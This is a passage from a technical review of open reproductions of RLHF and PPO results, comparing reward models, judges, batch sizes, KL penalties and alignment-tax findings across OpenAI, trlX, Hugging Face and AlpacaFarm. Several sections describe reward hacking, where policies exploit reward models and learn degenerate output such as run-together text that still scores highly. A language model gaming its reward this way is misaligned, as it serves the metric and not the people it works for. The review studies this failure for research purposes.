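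A larger batch can also help by giving the policy fewer updates in which to exploit the reward model, if the number of passes over the prompts stays the same. In trlX's dialogue experiment, one pass over the 200,000 prompts takes about 1,560 batches of 128, but only about 390 batches of 512. Havrilla and colleagues mention this benefit. A comparison of batch sizes therefore has to specify whether the runs make the same number of updates or process the same number of responses.

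They also recommend stopping early. They saw heavy overfitting to the reward model when training lasted too long or the KL penalty was too weak. Their learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. A lower rate, fewer updates and a stronger penalty all limit how far the policy moves, so loosening one may require tightening another. Response length, perplexity, KL divergence and regular reading of sample responses can show when to stop, which the reward curve cannot.

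### Is most of PPO unnecessary?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO solves problems that language models mostly do not have. PPO was designed for policies that start from random weights, where noisy updates can be destructive. An SFT model already gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expect noise to do much less harm.

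They propose REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action. It raises or lowers the response's log-probability according to how its total reward compares with a baseline $b$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x, y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The baseline can be as simple as the average of all past rewards. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. Neither method needs a value model, but RLOO has to generate several responses per prompt, and generation is often the slowest part of training.

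Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and the HH dataset, the reward rose steadily as they increased λ from 0 to 1, making PPO rely less on those predictions. They also removed clipping from the policy and value losses and saw no meaningful change. PPO had clipped less than 5% of the loss per batch on average.

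Both tests used the training reward, which can rise while quality falls, so the win rate is the more important result. On that measure, the REINFORCE-style method beat PPO in every combination of model and dataset, by 3.2% to 20.3%. The size of that advantage depends on how well PPO was tuned, and PPO has more settings to get wrong.

Like Zheng and colleagues, Ahmadian and colleagues found PPO's clipping unimportant and consider the KL penalty essential. The penalty limits how far the policy may move from the SFT model. Ahmadian and colleagues keep it in REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, because optimizing the reward without it makes the text less coherent.

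Xu and colleagues defend PPO against DPO rather than REINFORCE. They argue that DPO can favor responses missing from the comparison data. In their example, the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each and never produces C, and the comparison data contains only a preference for A over B. DPO can minimize its loss by giving A 10%, B 0% and C 90%, because the loss doesn't depend on C. PPO's KL penalty prevents this. Real language models give every response some probability, so the example exaggerates the danger, but DPO has the same weakness when training them.

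In their experiments, well-tuned PPO beat DPO on every task, from dialogue to programming. Their 34-billion-parameter model scored 22.4% on CodeContest, compared with 16.4% for the larger AlphaCode. They credit normalized advantages, large batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy as a moving average. The moving reference relaxes the KL penalty over time, whereas OpenAI and Zheng et al. kept the reference fixed.

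The two papers are consistent with each other. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that RLOO beat DPO, so both papers favor methods that score new responses from the current policy. Xu and colleagues provide no evidence that PPO beats REINFORCE. Testing that would require comparing PPO, using Xu and colleagues' settings, with RLOO on the same reward model, prompts and compute.

More recent work has kept the KL penalty but made the value model optional. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes the penalty as the protection against incoherent text that exploits the reward model. In 2025, Shah and colleagues found stable settings for the penalty without using a value model. When Glass and colleagues used PPO in 2026, they kept the value model but set λ to 1, the setting that worked best for Ahmadian and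 colleagues.

REINFORCE's failure in the VeXact experiments showed that simpler methods still need generation and training software that compute matching token probabilities. The finding that clipping rarely matters also depends on this match, and changing the clipping range would not fix a mismatch.

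## Were OpenAI's summarization results recovered?

OpenAI's 2020 summarization work is easier to reproduce than InstructGPT because its data are public and its outputs are short. CarperAI trained a full set of models on these data with trlX in 2023, and Hugging Face trained another in 2024. Both found that PPO produced better summaries than supervised fine-tuning alone, and Hugging Face also found that the results improved with model size, as OpenAI had. It is harder to tell whether the improvements were as large as OpenAI's, because each project measured them differently.

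Copying also worked poorly as a way to summarize Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues considered training on news articles, but their labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, so a model could do well by copying the opening.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the reference summary, which the Reddit user had written for their own post.

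| Model | Preferred to the reference summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| PPO, 6.7 billion parameters | About 70% |
| PPO, 6.7 billion parameters, adjusted for length | About 65% |

In OpenAI's results, training on human feedback helped more than making the supervised model ten times larger, and the larger PPO model was better than the smaller one. A successful reproduction should show both effects.

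The adjustment for length matters because the PPO models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO and supervised models to length.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. The PPO models did better than the supervised ones on all four, most clearly on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model scored 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

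OpenAI trained the people who made these judgments and monitored them throughout. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with OpenAI's researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Few open projects could afford such an evaluation, or the roughly 320 GPU-days that OpenAI spent on PPO for its larger model.

OpenAI also reported a failure that a reproduction might encounter. It trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. The summaries first improved, then got worse while the reward model's scores continued to rise. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

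### Hugging Face's reproduction

Hugging Face trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It ran the whole pipeline with four random seeds at each size, and published the models and training logs, including those of failed runs. PPO training lasted a million episodes, as in OpenAI's work, or about 8.6 passes through the Reddit posts.

Hugging Face used a single learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for every stage and model size. This may have produced somewhat weaker models than a separate search for each stage would have, but it makes the improvement with size more convincing, because that improvement can't have come from tuning the larger models more carefully.

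The reward models improved with size. The table shows how often they gave the higher score to the summary a human labeler preferred, on comparisons not used in training.

| Comparisons | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| News articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |

On Reddit posts, the accuracy of Hugging Face's reward models rose by an average of about 2.2 percentage points with each doubling in model size, close to OpenAI's estimate of 1.8. On news articles, which neither project used to train its reward models, OpenAI reported accuracies of 62.4% for its 1.3-billion-parameter model and 66.5% for its 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Hugging Face's were similar or slightly higher. The two projects may not have tested exactly the same news comparisons, but both used the judgments of OpenAI's labelers, so the news results are their closest numerical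 match.

The results also contain a puzzle that OpenAI's labeling method probably explains. Hugging Face grouped the Reddit comparisons by the labeler's confidence, numbered from 1 to 9, and was surprised that the reward models did well at very low confidence. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had these accuracies:

| Confidence value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
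| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

OpenAI's labelers used a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Both 1 and 9 would then mean a strong preference, and values near 5 would mean the labeler could hardly decide. On this reading, the reward model was most accurate where labelers were surest, which is a good sign that it learned something about their preferences.

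To evaluate the finished policies, Hugging Face asked GPT-3.5 whether a policy's summary or the reference summary better covered the important points of a post without irrelevant details. Hugging Face randomized the order of the two summaries because language models used as judges can favor one position. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the references nearly 80% of the time. The win rate generally rose with model size, apart from two failed runs at the smallest size.

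Hugging Face's 2.8-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models both outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. This is the only direct comparison between the two projects' finished models, and it favors Hugging Face's because they are two to five times larger. A more even comparison for the largest Pythia model would be with OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which is unreleased.

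### Two 1-billion-parameter runs that collapsed

Two of the four PPO runs at 1 billion parameters went wrong. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, compared with 18 for OpenAI's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14 for its 6.7-billion-parameter one. GPT-3.5 preferred the two runs' summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

The failed policies had learned to write without spaces. Hugging Face prints one summary that begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce)" and ends, still without spaces, by asking for opinions and advice. A reader can work out what the post was about, but it is a poor summary.

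Responses in these runs had at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 85 means that the policy made each token, on average, at least five times as likely as the SFT model would have. With β at 0.05, the penalty lowered the reward by about 4.25 points in that run and 2.5 points in the other. Both runs still ended with a higher total reward than the healthy ones, so PPO was maximizing its objective, and the reward model must have given the run-together text very high scores.

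OpenAI's over-optimized policy failed in a similar way. Its summaries of different posts reused the same misspelled phrases and often ended with "pls halp", but they too kept the rough gist. OpenAI produced this failure by weakening the KL penalty, while Hugging Face encountered it with the penalty at OpenAI's normal setting.

The reward model is the most likely cause of the collapse. It had 1 billion parameters and was the least accurate of the three. On one batch of comparisons it was right only 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the largest model was right 65.3% of the time. An excessive learning rate is less likely, because OpenAI trained its 1.3-billion-parameter policy at five times Hugging Face's rate without a collapse.

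Small models do not always fail on this task. The other two seeds avoided the collapse, as did the 1-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face later used to test TRL's new PPO trainer. Four runs at each size are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but a team that trained only one 1-billion-parameter model could easily have concluded that its code was broken.

### Does PPO only make summaries longer?

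Like OpenAI's policies, the Pythia models wrote longer summaries after PPO, and GPT-3.5 preferred longer summaries. Hugging Face therefore grouped the summaries by length relative to the reference summary and compared the PPO and SFT models within each group. In the 6.9-billion-parameter run that it examined most closely, the PPO model outperformed the SFT model at every length.

OpenAI instead controlled for length by fitting a statistical model that predicted the labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. It then calculated the win rate for summaries of equal length. Hugging Face doesn't give a single length-adjusted figure, so its result confirms that length doesn't explain all of PPO's benefit, but it can't be compared with OpenAI's 65%.

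In one published sample, a man who has been with his girlfriend for five years writes that he has fallen for a friend. The 1-billion-parameter SFT model's summary mentions only his feelings for the friend, while the PPO model's summary also includes the girlfriend and his uncertainty about what to do. This difference fits OpenAI's finding that PPO mainly improved coverage.

In another sample post, a mother wakes her child with a loud television, and the child takes revenge by playing music with enough bass to shake the walls. The PPO model's summary wrongly attributes the shaking to the mother, but Hugging Face's largest reward model scored it 1.331, almost the same as the accurate reference summary's 1.336.

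One example is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. OpenAI's labelers rated accuracy separately and found that PPO improved it, whereas Hugging Face asked GPT-3.5 for a single overall choice. Hugging Face's results therefore do not show whether it reproduced the gain in accuracy as well as the gain in coverage.

Hugging Face also compared the trained models with the original Pythia models token by token. Most tokens in the fine-tuned models' summaries were ones the pretrained model would have ranked first at that point. The fine-tuned models differed mainly in how they began a summary and in stopping at the end instead of rambling on. Much of the ability to summarize therefore seems to come from pretraining, which is a reason to expect different percentages from projects that start with different base models.

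### Can GPT-3.5 stand in for human readers?

Hugging Face compared GPT-3.5's choices with those of its own reward models:

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labelers | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only 40% of the time, which is strange because random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. This means the two tended to prefer opposite summaries. Yet the same reward model agreed with people well above chance, and only 4 points less often than the 2.8-billion-parameter model did.

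Hugging Face concludes that the smallest reward model learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. That is possible, but the two smaller reward models would then have to rank about a third of all pairs differently, even though they were trained on the same data. An error in this measurement could also explain the result.

If the figure is right, it would help explain why the collapsed policies did so badly when GPT-3.5 judged them. Those policies would still be bad, since people would surely reject text without spaces too. But the figure also raises the possibility that GPT-3.5 judged the two healthy 1-billion-parameter runs by a standard their reward model never learned.

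The larger reward models, by contrast, agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with the people who supplied their training data. This could be harmless if individual labelers are inconsistent, and GPT-3.5 and the reward models both come closer to what most people would choose. But the reward models and GPT-3.5 may instead share a bias, such as a preference for longer text. GPT-3.5 would then rate a policy trained against such a reward model more highly than human readers would.

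The win rate of nearly 80% is good evidence that the largest model learned to write summaries that GPT-3.5 prefers, but weaker evidence about how many people would prefer them. Hugging Face's paper compares GPT-3.5 only with the reward models. Hugging Face could have tested directly whether GPT-3.5 agrees with people by asking it to judge the comparisons that OpenAI's labelers had already judged, which were available.

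The choice of judge can matter even when the summaries stay the same. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit data with PPO and with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how often two automatic judges preferred each model to the SFT model:

| Judge | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|
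| GPT-4 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| A small public reward model | 65.8% | 62.7% |

Both judges found a clear improvement over supervised fine-tuning, but they disagreed about its size and about which algorithm was better. A difference of a few points between two projects that used different judges is therefore very weak evidence that one project's model is better.

### trlX's evaluation by people

Havrilla and colleagues did use human annotators. They trained models with 440 million to 20 billion parameters on the Reddit data and asked the annotators to choose between two summaries of the same post, one from the PPO model and one from the SFT model of the same size. The annotators preferred the PPO model's summary in more than 70% of comparisons at both 6 billion and 20 billion parameters.

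They conclude that their win rates are comparable to those in the original work. Their chart includes a similar OpenAI figure for reference, but that figure is the win rate of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model against human-written summaries, while their own win rates are measured against an SFT model.

The Bradley-Terry model, which is also used in reward models, allows a rough conversion. OpenAI's larger PPO model won 70% of comparisons against the references, or odds of 2.33, and its 13-billion-parameter supervised model won 43%, or odds of 0.75. The ratio is about 3.1, so the PPO model should beat the supervised model about 76% of the time. trlX's result of over 70% is in the same range, which supports the claim that the two are comparable. The conversion assumes that preferences between models are consistent, and OpenAI's supervised model was twice the size of the PPO model.

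The trlX paper does not report how many comparisons each win rate is based on. With 100 comparisons, a win rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a real difference from OpenAI's result could go undetected.

Comparing each model with its own SFT version also doesn't show whether larger models write better summaries. A larger SFT model is a stronger baseline, so the win rate can stay the same while both models improve. This seems to happen in *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment*, where PPO beat supervised fine-tuning 70.4% of the time with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 68.4% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, as judged by GPT-4.

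The trlX policies also all used the same reward model, the team's most accurate, which had about 6 billion parameters. OpenAI and Hugging Face gave each policy a reward model the same size as the policy. trlX's small policies therefore had a better reward model than Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter policies, which may be one reason Havrilla and colleagues report no similar collapse. They also trained only eight layers, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward model.

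### A lower ROUGE score after PPO

trlX reproduced another pattern from OpenAI's work. The ROUGE score, based on overlap with the reference summary, was slightly lower after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning, even though people preferred the PPO summaries. Havrilla and colleagues describe this result for their 6.9-billion-parameter model but do not print the table of scores that they promise in the appendix.

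An earlier run with trlX showed the same trend, with the mean reward rising and the ROUGE scores falling. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, published soon after the release of ChatGPT, describes the run, which took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, through all three stages on the Reddit data. There was no human evaluation, and the report leaves readers to judge from a few samples whether the PPO summaries are better.

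This early run could not have shown much about how well the model would do on unseen posts, because the team took its PPO prompts from the validation data and then picked the final model by its mean reward on the same posts, according to Weights & Biases' first write-up of the project. A model that had learned to exploit the reward model on those posts would have looked like the best one.

A lower ROUGE score is weak evidence of a successful reproduction. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the PPO model. A faulty policy, such as one that wrote text without spaces, would also get a very low score.

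### How comparable are the three projects?

The projects differ in nearly every part of the measurement:

| | OpenAI, 2020 | trlX, 2023 | Hugging Face, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | OpenAI's own, in the style of GPT-3 | Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | Pythia |
| Policy sizes | 1.3B and 6.7B | 440M to 20B | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | About 6B for every policy | Same size as the policy |
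| Judge | Labelers trained by OpenAI | Human annotators | GPT-3.5 |
| Opponent | Reference summaries | SFT model of the same size | Reference summaries |
| Best result | About 70% | Over 70% | Nearly 80% |

Hugging Face's figure in the last row is 10 points higher than OpenAI's, but the two projects share only the opponent, and the change of judge alone could account for the gap. The similar figures for OpenAI and trlX don't show a close match either, because one measures wins against reference summaries and the other measures wins against an SFT model.

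Despite these differences, the results agree more on the direction of the effects than on their size. All three projects found that PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning, as judged by two groups of people and one language model. The later Pythia and Llama 2 results also show this improvement, so a quirk of one judge or base model is unlikely to explain it.

There is less evidence for the improvement with model size. Of the two open projects, only Hugging Face measured it against a fixed opponent, using a language model as the judge. The reward models' accuracy, measured with human labels, also rose with size, which supports the trend. The four seeds make it unlikely that the trend came from one lucky run, although the failures at 1 billion parameters exaggerate the difference between the smallest models and the rest.

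### Who was first?

Havrilla and colleagues describe their examples as "the first known open-source replications" of several well-known RLHF models. Three months later, Hugging Face said it was the first to openly reproduce the "scaling behaviors" of OpenAI's summarization work.

The two claims are compatible because Hugging Face's is narrower. trlX was the first to produce an open summarizer that people preferred to its supervised version. Hugging Face was the first of the two to show that reward-model accuracy and win rates against the same reference summaries both rise with model size. The trlX study could not have shown this for the whole pipeline because it used one reward model throughout and compared each model size against a different baseline.

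Researchers now use the task to test new methods. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and reward model already trained on the Reddit data, limits responses to 50 tokens and uses GPT-4 to compare them with the reference summaries. Because these models are already trained, a research team can begin at the pipeline's third stage.

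## Were InstructGPT's instruction-following results recovered?

OpenAI released the human comparisons and one of the trained policies from its summarization work, but released neither for InstructGPT. Reimplementers could therefore test only parts of the InstructGPT result, using other prompts, base models and judges. Their best-supported finding is that people prefer a PPO model's answers to those of the SFT model it started from in roughly 60% of comparisons. The evidence for OpenAI's other claims is much weaker.

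### The results to reproduce

The main results to reproduce are that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and that they preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured both on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. PPO-ptx also limited the performance drops on public benchmarks, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2.

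InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when OpenAI put a few examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

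Few open projects have tried to reproduce these results, partly because human judgments are expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid about $300 for 1,000 human comparisons. As a substitute, they had OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, choose between two responses, at $12 per 1,000 comparisons for evaluation and $6 per 1,000 for training data.

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% versus 66% of the time), but its judgments were far too consistent. On a measure of how much single judgments deviate from the majority, people scored 0.35 and GPT-4 only 0.10.

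The consistency of GPT-4's comparisons hid over-optimization. As training pushed the reward-model score higher, the win rate rose and then fell with human comparisons, but it never fell with GPT-4's. A researcher relying on GPT-4 alone would conclude that long training is safe and also pick the wrong method.

Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and randomly reversed a quarter of their choices when producing training data. Training on this data led to over-optimization, as training on human choices had. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent labels, which make the reward model less accurate and so give the policy more errors to exploit. The simulated annotators used for evaluation, whose choices were not reversed, agreed with the human majority 65% of the time.

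### Does the simulation rank methods correctly?

The project started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, and divided its data in roughly InstructGPT's proportions: 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 pairs to compare and 20,000 prompts for PPO. It trained models with several methods, using simulated comparisons and then again using human ones. The table shows their win rates on 805 instructions against Davinci003, an OpenAI instruction model also trained with PPO. For the methods that learn from comparisons, simulated annotators provided both the training comparisons and the judgments in the simulated column, and people provided both in the human column.

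| Model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for short answers | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, asked for short answers | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT plus training on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001, an earlier OpenAI model | 24.4% | 32.5% |
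| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Best-of-1,024 sampling draws 1,024 responses from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on responses selected this way.

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. That figure includes very different models, such as GPT-4 and untrained LLaMA, which any reasonable judge would rank correctly. Among the project's own six models, the correlation is 0.94, because only the two SFT models swap places. Six models is a small sample, but both rankings put PPO first and best of 1,024 second.

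The simulation is a poor guide to absolute quality. PPO ranks below Davinci003 in the simulated column and above it in the human one. Models trained on simulated rather than human comparisons also did worse when people judged their outputs. The noise that makes the simulated annotators realistic also makes them less useful for training. PPO trained on them won 43% of human comparisons, no better than the SFT model, while PPO trained on GPT-4's consistent choices won 50%.

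### What PPO added in AlpacaFarm

When humans provided the training comparisons and judged the outputs, PPO raised the SFT model's win rate from 44.3% to 55.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these win rates imply that people would prefer the PPO model to the SFT model about 61% of the time.

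Some of that gain may come from longer responses. The average response grew from 278 characters to 637 after PPO. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but responses were capped at 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) Both human and simulated annotators tended to prefer longer answers, and the win rates do not adjust for this.

Length also explains why a 7-billion-parameter model appears to beat ChatGPT in the table. Dubois and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In AlpacaEval, a related automatic test without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model 44%.

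By the same conversion, the PPO model should beat the original pretrained LLaMA about 95% of the time, a rough counterpart to OpenAI's 85%, and the SFT model should beat it about 92% of the time. Beating the pretrained model is therefore a weak test of the reinforcement learning code, because a project whose PPO stage did nothing would still pass. Comparing the PPO model with the SFT model is much more informative.

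PPO's advantage also depended on stopping early. Performance usually peaked near the start of a 390-step run, and the PPO models compared in the team's training experiments came from steps 30 and 40. The best β was 0.02 with human comparisons and 0.002 with simulated ones. Starting the value model from the reward model raised the reward much more than starting it from the SFT model, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that both converged to similar results.

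### trlX on the HH dataset

The trlX team (Havrilla and colleagues) tested the pipeline on multi-turn conversations instead of single instructions, using the helpfulness part of the HH dataset. Their best reward model, based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, identified the preferred reply in 72% of test pairs. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 64% on the same kind of choice with one example in its prompt.

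InstructGPT's reward models were also about 72% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labelers who had supplied their training data, and about 70% accurate for other labelers. Similar accuracy does not show that the reward models were equally good, because accuracy depends on how different the two responses in each pair are.

The team then trained models with 160 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters. At every size, human annotators preferred the PPO model to the SFT model at least 60% of the time. They were instructed to choose the more helpful response even if the user had requested something harmful, whereas OpenAI's final evaluation prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness.

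The SFT baseline may have been weaker than OpenAI's. It was trained on the preferred replies in HH, which were written by language models, while OpenAI's contractors wrote complete demonstrations. A reply can be preferred only because the other one is worse. ILQL, trlX's offline method, also reached at least 60% with much less computation, so the result is not specific to PPO.

### PPO-max against the SFT model and ChatGPT

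For English, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on 160,000 HH pairs and used their PPO-max recipe to train a LLaMA model. Human annotators compared it with the SFT model on two sets of prompts:

| English prompts | PPO-max preferred | SFT preferred | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Testing helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

The remainder is presumably ties. Excluding it, PPO-max won about 93% of the comparisons on harmlessness but only 59% on helpfulness. The Chinese model also improved on both. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar to people's, but included more ties on harmlessness and showed a larger improvement in helpfulness.

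The helpfulness result is close to those of the other projects:

| Project | Judge | PPO preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Crowdworkers | About 61%, converted from win rates against Davinci003 |
| trlX | Human annotators | At least 60% at each of four sizes |
| PPO-max, English helpfulness | Human annotators | 59%, without ties |
| OpenRLHF | GPT-4 | 63.5% |

Hu and colleagues trained OpenRLHF's reward model on about 200,000 comparisons from HH and two other public datasets, so three of the four projects share some data. The projects handle ties differently, and trlX's figure is a minimum, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, different teams using different code found a moderate improvement, so it is unlikely to be the result of one faulty implementation or one lucky run. DeepSpeed-Chat is not in the table because its developers published no preference evaluation.

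The evidence comparing PPO-max with ChatGPT is narrower. Zheng and colleagues describe their models' alignment as "comparable" to ChatGPT's, though they acknowledge that the models still lag behind it. The comparison used only prompts that test harmlessness, not ordinary helpfulness, and GPT-4 was the only judge. The English SFT model lost to ChatGPT on 45% of the prompts, and PPO-max reduced this to 24%. For Chinese, losses fell from 37% to 29%. Fewer losses may mean more ties rather than more wins.

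### Does supervised fine-tuning cause the benchmark losses?

Researchers call the loss of other abilities during this kind of training the alignment tax. OpenAI had tried to reduce it by mixing pretraining text into PPO. Havrilla and colleagues argue that the tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Their evidence is a set of 20-billion-parameter models, including one that went straight from pretraining to PPO:

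| Training | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | 0.259 | 0.535 | 0.485 |
| SFT | 0.505 | 0.041 | 0.462 | 0.378 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.529 | 0.037 | 0.463 | 0.383 |
| PPO without SFT | 0.618 | 0.227 | 0.548 | 0.468 |
| ILQL | 0.709 | 0.251 | 0.541 | 0.482 |

LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, TriviaQA how well it answers factual questions, and HellaSwag how well it picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered all three scores, and PPO afterwards barely changed them. PPO without SFT lowered scores much less on average, but it still reduced the LAMBADA score by 0.102, almost half the drop from SFT. At 6.9 billion parameters, however, PPO without SFT raised the LAMBADA score from 0.564 to 0.605.

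In this experiment, the SFT run was more harmful than the PPO run. But the two runs differed in several ways besides the training method, so the result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is more harmful in general.

trlX's SFT learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, about 5 times what Ouyang and colleagues used for their two smaller SFT models and 10 times what they used for the largest. It was also between 6 and 50 times trlX's PPO rates. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs and trlX for one, which partly offsets the difference between their SFT rates, but the trlX model still took much larger steps.

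PPO also had constraints that SFT lacked. It used a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving away from its starting point, and according to the main text it trained only eight layers. The appendix, however, lists eight as the number of frozen layers, which would be a much weaker constraint. The paper lists no frozen layers for SFT.

The training text could also matter. If the preferred HH replies were mediocre, imitating them would teach the model to write mediocre text. ILQL also learned from HH replies and lost almost nothing at 20 billion parameters, so training on this data does not always cause the damage. But ILQL learns which replies to avoid as well as which to favor.

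The reported human win rates also don't include the model that skipped SFT. That model may have kept its old abilities because it learned less about being an assistant. A fair test would compare SFT and PPO models that people find equally helpful, and include SFT runs with a lower learning rate and the same frozen layers.

Later research supports part of the argument. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had reached similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than SFT. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, while SFT may end up far from it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) derives a similar difference in a simple classification model, where even entirely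 correct examples can cause forgetting if the model also has to imitate their style.

If the distance a model moves during training causes the loss, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that limits this distance should also help. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found a smaller alignment tax than with ordinary SFT. So a large loss after SFT is partly due to how developers run it.

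The reinforcement learning stage can itself lower benchmark scores. Zheng and colleagues' PPO model scored lower than their SFT model on a Chinese exam benchmark. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic found that RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of its smaller models but, without any pretraining text, raised nearly all the scores of its 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. Model size may therefore be another reason the projects' results differ.

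### Open tests of PPO-ptx

Zheng and colleagues also tested OpenAI's remedy on C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. When they mixed pretraining text into PPO, the model recovered part of the accuracy it had lost. This agrees with OpenAI's finding, but it covers only multiple-choice questions in Chinese, not translation or the reading tests on which InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3.

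The labels in this experiment are also confusing. The paper defines PPO-max as including the pretraining text, but its chart shows PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models. The PPO-max model in the chart was presumably trained without that text, so its score may not reflect how well the full recipe performs.

Mixing in pretraining text may not be the best remedy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared it with averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. Averaging did better on two of three benchmarks and needs no pretraining data during RLHF. However, the RLHF method it describes generates several responses per prompt and fine-tunes on a selected subset. This is closer to AlpacaFarm's expert iteration than to PPO, so the comparison is not a direct test of PPO-ptx.

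### Data, algorithm or reward model?

Open projects also had to replace OpenAI's private demonstrations and rankings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) used its own conversation data to train Pythia and LLaMA models through all three stages, with trlX for PPO. Its prompts could have more than two ranked replies, so it could use OpenAI's loss over all pairs from a ranking, which cannot be tested on HH. Most other projects reused existing comparisons.

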